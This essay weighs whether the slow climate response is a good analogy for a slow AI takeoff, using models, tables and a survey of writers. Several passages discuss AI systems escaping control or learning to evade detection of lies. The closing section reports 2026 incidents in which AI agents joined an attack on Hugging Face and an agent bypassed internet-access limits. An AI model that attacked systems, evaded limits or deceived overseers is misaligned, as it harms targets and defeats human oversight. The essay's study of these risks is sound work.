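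Some of the damage would remain after temperatures fell. Seas would keep rising because ice sheets and deep water respond slowly, and parts of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet may already have passed the point where their loss is irreversible. Extinct species would not return, collapsed ecosystems could not easily reassemble, and nobody could simply recover the carbon released by thawing permafrost. UNEP's October report, quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026), warns that every additional year above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible change, as does every fraction of a degree.

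Not all of this is due to delay. More than 80% of tropical coral reefs bleached between 2023 and 2025, and UNEP sees only "a low possibility" that warm-water corals will survive this century under any scenario. If the world had followed the 1.9% path from 1990, it would have emitted about 560 billion tonnes less CO2 by now, and warming would be around 1.15°C instead of 1.4°C. Reefs would be in better condition at that temperature, but they were already bleaching on a large scale in 1998, when the planet was even cooler.

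### The case for a gradual start

A government that wanted to cut emissions in 1979 had very few low-carbon technologies to buy. Solar panels cost about $29 a watt in recent dollars, wind turbines were small and unreliable, and lithium-ion batteries were not yet on sale. Hydropower required suitable rivers. Nuclear power worked, but the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania had happened four months before Charney's group met.

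Nordhaus, who served on the National Research Council's 1983 committee, made the best-known economic case for starting slowly, with a low carbon price that would rise over time. Power stations and factories wear out, so replacing them on schedule is cheaper than scrapping them early. Later generations would probably be richer and have better technology. In his models from the early 1990s, the best policy cut emissions by only about 10% compared with no policy.

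The needs of poorer countries strengthen the case. The 1.9% path from 1990 would have allowed the whole world about 14 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, including land use. China and India alone now emit about 15 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. The path is gradual for the world as a whole, but hundreds of millions of people would have had to escape poverty using energy sources that were not yet affordable, or wait longer to escape it. Rich countries could have paid the difference, but they have been slow to deliver even the much smaller sums they promised.

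Other economists think a slow start costs more in the end. *The costs and benefits of environmental sustainability* argues that clear early signals lead companies to invent cleaner products and avoid building plants that will lose their value. It ranks "grow now, clean up later" as the most expensive option after never cleaning up. Its claim that an early start is better in all cases looks too strong, since Sanderson and O'Neill's planner usually spends little before 2020. Much of the disagreement is over whether clean technology gets cheaper with time or with use, and the history of solar power suggests that both matter.

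The Stern Review, a British government study of 2006, also urged early action. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost about 5% of world output, according to *Climate and development*. That is the cost of never acting, so it doesn't measure what a few decades of delay cost.

The gradual case is a good defence of governments that made no deep cuts in the 1980s, but a poor one of what they did afterwards, because a carbon price that rises slowly still has to start. Governments did less than even Nordhaus recommended. Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990 and the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, but most of the world's emissions still had no carbon price by then.

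### What an earlier response could have changed

The realistic options were research, energy efficiency, carbon prices and nuclear power. The table gives rough estimates of what they might have achieved by 2025. The estimates use the cumulative rule for warming and assume that developed countries' fossil emissions would otherwise have stayed near 14.5 billion tonnes a year. The last row counts from 1980 and assumes that emissions on that path keep growing by 6% a decade until 2025. Several rows overlap, so they cannot be added together.

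| Earlier response | CO2 avoided, billion tonnes | Warming avoided so far |
|---|---|---|
| Research and subsidies that bring solar and wind forward by ten years | at least 40 | 0.02°C |
| Carbon prices worldwide from 1990, cutting fossil emissions by 6.8% | about 75 | 0.03°C |
| Nuclear power in developed countries, cutting their emissions by a quarter over the 1990s, as in France a decade earlier | about 110 | 0.05°C |
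| Efficiency and other measures that cut developed countries' emissions by 2% a year from 1990 | about 140 | 0.06°C |
| Sanderson and O'Neill's cheapest 2°C path from 1980 | about 280 | 0.13°C |

A person in 2026 would hardly notice these small differences in warming. The larger benefit would be more time to limit warming to 1.5°C. On the path in the last row, the remaining budget for 1.5°C would be about 450 billion tonnes instead of 170 billion, and emissions would be roughly a third lower. If emissions then held steady, the budget would last about fifteen years instead of four.

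Research was the easiest of these to achieve, since it cost little and threatened few people, yet the US government still cut its solar programme. Carbon prices were harder to introduce. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a broad energy tax, which passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. A European Commission plan for a carbon and energy tax also failed in the early 1990s. Nuclear power was growing more expensive in the United States and had lost much of its public support even before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Few countries could have quickly copied France, which had a centralised state, one national electricity company and almost no oil of its own.

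How well the world has done against the best feasible response therefore depends on a political judgement that no climate or economic model can settle. Suppose that warming would have reached 3.5°C without a response, and that current policies lead to 2.8°C. If the best governments could have managed was 2.5°C, they have achieved 70% of what was possible. The figure falls to 47% if they could have held warming to 2°C, and to 35% if they could have held it to 1.5°C. Someone who thinks the Senate would have blocked any serious carbon price in 1990 will choose 70%, while someone who thinks a determined president could have won that vote will choose a lower figure.

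## Argument by analogy: which reading fits slow takeoff

Governments acted too late to hold warming to 1.5°C, whether they managed 70% of what was possible or only 35%. That is enough for the slow-takeoff argument, which requires only that a long warning does not guarantee action in time. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that societies waste long warnings, which many people cite the climate record to support.

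### How writers on AI use the climate record

In October 2023, shortly before a British summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said of climate change that "it took the international community too long to coordinate an effective global response", according to OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*. He added that the world must not repeat this delay with AI. But he also suggested that oversight of AI could start with a body like the IPCC, which is part of the climate response he criticised.

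*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) matches the two cases more closely. It compares climate change to a "soft", or slow, takeoff because temperatures rise by a few degrees over a century. It blames denial for dangerous delays in government action on climate, and suggests that advanced AI may leave less room for delay. But denial explains only part of the delay on climate. The US Senate's stated objections to a treaty like Kyoto, for instance, were about fairness and cost.

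In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith dates the first calculations of the greenhouse effect to 1896, attention at the highest levels of government to the late 1960s, and the beginnings of scientific consensus to the 1980s. He finds the comparison with AI sobering but concludes only that warnings are sometimes not enough. He also notes that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change.

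*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' legal duty to regulate AI, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply to people who think it is too early to worry about AI. Russell asks whether it is also too early to prevent the climate catastrophes predicted for later this century. He adds that it is harder to predict when superhuman AI will arrive, and that it might come considerably sooner than expected. His comparison works whether the response to climate warnings was a failure or a partial success, because it assumes only that starting early was right.

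*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes the spread of AI as closer to climate change than to the nuclear bomb, because many people acting in their own interest each add a little risk, and the risks build up until they require a global response.

In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, Steve Newman draws hope from the same history. He argues that, before practical substitutes for fossil fuels existed, the useful work was to study the problem, build organisations and win over the public and politicians, so that governments could act once the technology was good enough. His main example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, an American law with hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy. Groups that had spent years on climate policy supplied many of its better provisions. The example is weaker now, because the work that got the law passed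 couldn't protect it from the next change of government. In 2025, Congress ended or cut short some of its most important tax credits.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also finds successes in environmental policy, and its best example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. It attributes the treaty's success to a clear scientific consensus, alternatives to the harmful chemicals, and money and technology for developing countries. The alternatives are the hardest of these to reproduce for AI, because nobody yet has a reliably safe design to replace the risky ones.

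The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes encouragement from climate campaigners, though he doesn't claim that they have won. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*, he says people have kept fighting for decades in what "may seem like a desperate cause", and he thinks people worried about AI should do the same. This is a reason to keep trying, but it is little evidence of how likely they are to succeed.

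*Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, focuses more on the movement's own mistakes. For years, campaigners treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore dismissed it in 1992 as "a kind of laziness" and had changed his mind by 2008, but many vulnerable places got help late. Campaigners also wrote off China as an obstacle, and it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. In the essay's view, both mistakes are recurring in AI, where people may neglect to prepare for harm they fail to prevent and may assume that China will never cooperate.

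### Whether climate change is the wrong comparison

Some people think climate change is the wrong precedent because people resist imminent death much harder than gradual damage. Governments have regulated companies and invaded countries over far smaller threats than extinction. They have also avoided nuclear war for eighty years, which on this view is a better guide to how they would treat an AI that was about to kill everyone. A few rich countries hold most of the world's computing industry, so they could bargain with each other more easily than 200 countries can over emissions.

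*International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022), which presents an economic model of climate catastrophe, separates the harm that a country's policies do to other countries from the harm that today's generation does to future ones. Climate change involves both. If an AI takeoff lasted ten years, most of the people who took the risks would still be alive to suffer the consequences, so they would have less reason to leave the problem to their grandchildren, though they could still leave it to their rivals.

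The objection also assumes that leaders recognise the danger while they can still stop it. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna doubts this. Covid-19 was an immediate threat to the people in charge, and Western governments had at least a month's warning while it spread in China. Most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, and people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where sceptics look prudent and anyone who wants early action looks panicky.

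The pandemic doesn't entirely support her argument, though. Most governments took about two months to be convinced, but then they shut down much of public life within days. Two months was far too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for an AI takeoff lasting several years. A later comment beneath her post adds that governments generally acted sooner against new variants, so institutions may improve with practice, at least when the next warning resembles the last one.

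Krakovna's example of SARS shows why that condition matters. Health authorities had learned from the 2003 outbreak, but people with covid-19 could spread it without symptoms, so those lessons did not fully apply. A more capable AI system could differ from its predecessors just as much.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who cite the climate record may be making a strong claim, that societies waste long warnings, or a weak one, that long warnings do not ensure action in time. The table shows whether each claim holds under each reading.

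| | If the failure reading is right | If the partial-success reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim: societies waste long warnings | One case supports it | This case counts against it, because the warnings led to useful action |
| Weak claim: long warnings do not ensure action in time | Supported | Still supported, because the action came too late for some goals |

The weak claim holds even on the partial-success reading. If the response caused the entire 0.7°C fall in expected warming, governments still had 36 years between the Charney report and the Paris Agreement, and the last realistic chance of staying below 1.5°C disappeared soon afterwards.

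One could object that 1.5°C is an arbitrary standard. *Notes from the other existential risk* criticizes campaigners for treating it as a cliff edge, which the science never described, and Newman calls temperature targets "rallying cries". Missing the target is therefore weaker evidence that governments acted too late than permanent losses are. If part of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet is already beyond saving, action came too late for that ice, regardless of the treaties.

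The weak claim is true but doesn't prove much. Someone who gives humanity a 95% chance of handling a slow takeoff well can accept it without changing their mind. It refutes only the idea that gradual development is safe by itself. Most of the serious disagreement is about how much safer a slow takeoff is than a fast one.

The partial-success reading weakens the argument that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Krakovna writes that she isn't sure it would be, unless institutions improve. But extra time helped a great deal with climate change. If the warming expected over a century had arrived in five years, nobody would have had affordable solar panels, and governments would have had no chance to copy each other's policies. People may well waste some of the time a slow takeoff would give them, but the climate record is still a good reason to want that time.

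### A warning, a lag and a point of no return

A simple model shows what the argument needs. It has a warning, a response that follows after some lag, and a point of no return after which the response no longer works:

margin = years from warning to point of no return − response lag

A positive margin means the response comes in time. The table applies lags from the climate record to two invented AI scenarios, one with ten years between the warning and the point of no return and one with thirty. Nobody knows how long the real interval is, or whether there is one.

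| Climate response and starting date | Lag, years | Margin in invented 10-year scenario | Margin in invented 30-year scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| First climate treaty, from 1990 | 2 | +8 | +28 |
| First climate treaty, from 1979 | 13 | −3 | +17 |
| Paris Agreement, from 1990 | 25 | −15 | +5 |
| Paris Agreement, from 1979 | 36 | −26 | −6 |
| Lasting fall in world emissions, from 1990 | over 36 | below −26 | below −6 |
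| Lasting fall in world emissions, from 1979 | over 47 | below −37 | below −17 |

The top four rows vary widely with the starting date, but the last two matter most because signing a treaty does not stop the warming. Judged by those two rows, a society that responded to AI as slowly as it did to climate change would be too late in both scenarios.

The climate and AI timelines should start from comparable warnings. Measuring the climate lag from 1990, when governments had an official international assessment, makes it shorter. But the AI timeline should then also start at an equally authoritative warning, which would leave fewer years before the point of no return.

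Applying the whole climate lag to AI probably exaggerates the danger. From 1979, the first IPCC assessment took eleven years, a treaty took two more, and carrying out what the treaty was for took at least another 34. So nearly three quarters of the delay came after governments had formally agreed that there was a problem. Some of that was political resistance, but much of it was physical, since power stations last for decades and cleaner ones were expensive. A company can stop training an AI system the day it decides to. If carrying out an AI agreement took one year (another invented figure), and the other two stages took as long as they did for climate, the total lag would be 14 years. That would be four years too late in the ten-year scenario and 16 years early in the other.

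There is a good argument that carrying out the response could take much longer than a year. *My AGI Threat Model* describes a slow takeoff in which accidents get steadily worse and end in irreversible catastrophe. In this scenario, more and more groups can build the dangerous kind of system. Nobody can prove that a safe version is impossible, so people keep trying, and the only way to find out whether a safety method works may be to run a system that could escape. A safer design would require many years of research, so part of the response would have to wait for an invention, as part of the climate response did with clean energy.

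The kind of warning matters too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* looks for events that come early enough to act on, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and take people by surprise. If problems accumulate slowly, people may get used to them. But an accident bad enough to convince everyone is more likely to happen late, when AI systems are more powerful and less time remains.

### When a late response still helps

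In the model, a response that comes one year late is worthless. That is wrong for most climate damage, which gets a little worse with each extra tonne of CO2, so late cuts still help. It may be right for some AI risks, where harm occurs only past a threshold.

The table compares graded harm with threshold harm, again using invented numbers. Graded harm builds up evenly over 40 years and stops when the response arrives. Threshold harm happens all at once in year 30, unless the response has arrived by then. The response times are the lags to the first climate treaty and the Paris Agreement.

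| Response arrives after | Graded harm prevented | Threshold harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 95% | 100% |
| 13 years | 68% | 100% |
| 25 years | 38% | 100% |
| 36 years | 10% | 0% |

When harm is graded, every delay adds to it, but acting late still prevents some. When harm has a threshold, the first 30 years of delay can do no damage and the next year can do all of it. Newman concedes this in a footnote, writing that for the more extreme AI risks "there is no prize for partial success".

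He is right in his footnote that the final result is all or nothing, but he underestimates the value of acting earlier. In practice, nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to fall at any point in the 40 years, a response after 36 years has a 10% chance of coming in time and one after 25 years has a 38% chance, the same percentages as in the graded column. Each year of earlier action therefore improves the odds. A pause in AI development could help in the same way, because pushing the threshold back by ten years improves the margin as much as responding ten years sooner.

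Newman thinks most AI harms, such as spam, job losses and automated crime, are graded. The big exception is the point at which an AI system could escape human control. Kaj Sotala explains why a slow takeoff could still reach that point. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), he describes the usual worry that an AI system would improve so quickly that it gained enough power to dominate the world. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), he argues that this is too narrow, because a system with far less power could still put human society at catastrophic risk. He calls this lower threshold a "major strategic advantage".

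People might also hand over that power voluntarily. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala imagines a company that gives an AI system free rein because of competitive pressure. In another scenario, the system officially only gives advice, but the advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The company would have lost control without any single event that its managers could recognise as the time to step in.

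### How much one case can teach

The strong claim is about how societies usually behave, so a single case can't settle it. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how little one case should change someone's belief. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

Suppose there are two possibilities. Either societies are "wasteful" and squander 70% of long warnings, or they are "responsive" and squander 40%. A person starts out thinking that both are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. They then decide that societies squandered the climate warnings:

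new odds = old odds × (0.7 ÷ 0.4) = 1.75

Odds of 1.75 to 1 equal a probability of 64%. If they decide that societies used the warnings well, they multiply their starting odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.6 and get 33%. The last column shows what they should then expect for the next long warning, such as one about AI.

| What the person concludes | Chance that societies are wasteful | Chance that they squander the next long warning |
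|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 55% |
| Societies squandered the climate warnings | 64% | 59% |
| Societies used the climate warnings well | 33% | 50% |
| Societies squandered the climate warnings but used the ozone warnings well | 47% | 54% |

So fully accepting the failure reading raises the forecast for AI by only four percentage points, and adding the ozone treaty almost cancels the change. Scientists warned in 1974 that common chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them thirteen years later. Someone who starts with more extreme assumptions about the two kinds of society will change their forecast more, but would need a reason for those assumptions.

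The weak claim, by contrast, is that societies don't always respond in time, and one clear failure is enough to prove it.

More cases would help with the strong claim. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* takes this approach, using humanity's usual response to crises as its guide and deliberately ignoring most details specific to AI. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* adds the case of nuclear weapons. People disagreed about whether these weapons threatened humanity's existence when they were invented, and the author thinks this disagreement helps explain why governments built and still have them.

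Choosing the cases fairly is difficult because people who expect AI to go badly tend to mention climate change and the pandemic, optimists mention ozone, and the warnings that societies dealt with easily are mostly forgotten. The cases also overlap, since many of the same governments handled all of them, so ten such examples would teach less than ten independent ones.

### Where climate change and AI differ

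The most important difference is that clean energy eventually became cheaper than fossil fuels for most new power plants, so even people who don't care about the climate now buy solar panels. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever become the cheaper choice, and thinks controls on nuclear weapons may be a better model. If he is right, the best evidence for the partial-success reading has no counterpart in AI.

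Safety could still be a commercial advantage. A business doesn't want an AI agent that deletes its files or breaks into its suppliers' computers, and will pay for one that behaves. But customers can reward only the behaviour they see. *My AGI Threat Model* gives the example of punishing an AI system for lying. Its developers can punish only the lies they catch, so the system may learn either to be honest or to avoid getting caught, and a customer could not easily tell which. Competition should therefore make AI more reliable in everyday use, but it may do little to prevent rare disasters.

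AI seems easier to govern than climate change because it has fewer decision-makers. Climate change has billions of emitters, while *Notes from the other existential risk* counts a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says nearly the opposite, that AI development involves more diverse actors than climate policy does. Both could be right at different times. Few companies can afford to build the most powerful systems now, but *My AGI Threat Model* predicts that more groups will be able to build dangerous ones as ideas spread and tools improve. If so, waiting could make AI harder to govern because dangerous systems would become cheap to build, whereas time helped climate policy by making clean energy cheap.

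AI also develops faster, so each year that governments spend arguing uses up a larger share of the time available, but they would have much less to rebuild. Replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and boilers costs many trillions of dollars, and Newman calls the cost of AI safety trivial in comparison. But he leaves out the benefits that companies and their customers lose by not rushing ahead with unsafe systems. This is a major omission, because the prospect of profit drives the race.

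*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that restraint is harder to defend for AI than for fossil fuels, because people claim AI will cure cancer and nobody claimed that of fossil fuels. This understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which helped hundreds of millions of people escape poverty. Restraint means giving up something valuable in both cases, though much of AI's value is still only promised.

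Newman finds some reassurance in the AI industry's attitude. For decades, few people in the fossil fuel business admitted that climate change was a problem, whereas many AI researchers openly discuss the dangers of their work. That should help governments recognise the problem sooner. It won't necessarily slow the companies down, because someone can believe both that AI is dangerous and that their own company should be the one to build it.

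Early mistakes are easier to reverse with AI than with climate change. A company can withdraw a faulty AI system within hours, whereas CO2 stays in the air. The exception is a system whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, since anyone may have copied them. But the worst mistakes could be much less reversible with AI. Newman thinks AI could kill everyone and sees no plausible way for climate change to do so.

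The danger from AI is also harder to measure. Thermometers record global warming, but no instrument can show how close an AI system is to escaping control, and successful prevention would look like another year in which nothing terrible happened. Individual AI accidents, however, are easier to see. Someone whose computers have been attacked by an AI system knows that something is wrong, whereas scientists needed years of statistics to link warming to human activity.

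Even visible accidents may change little. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to action that matched the scale of the problem. It follows the writer Roman Krznaric in arguing that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas at the same time. In the author's view, AI policy has plenty of ideas but no broad movement to keep up pressure after the shock of an accident fades.

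### What companies and governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 provide more direct evidence than any analogy. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September it announced a wider pause after another agent evaded limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). These responses took weeks, so they count against the strong claim, but the first pause did not prevent the second incident. Competition had already weakened a similar commitment at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which in February dropped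 its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer stop unless it had a significant lead (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, October 2026). OpenAI has shown that a company can pause training quickly after incidents involving its own systems, but nothing in the accord legally obliges its competitors to pause too.
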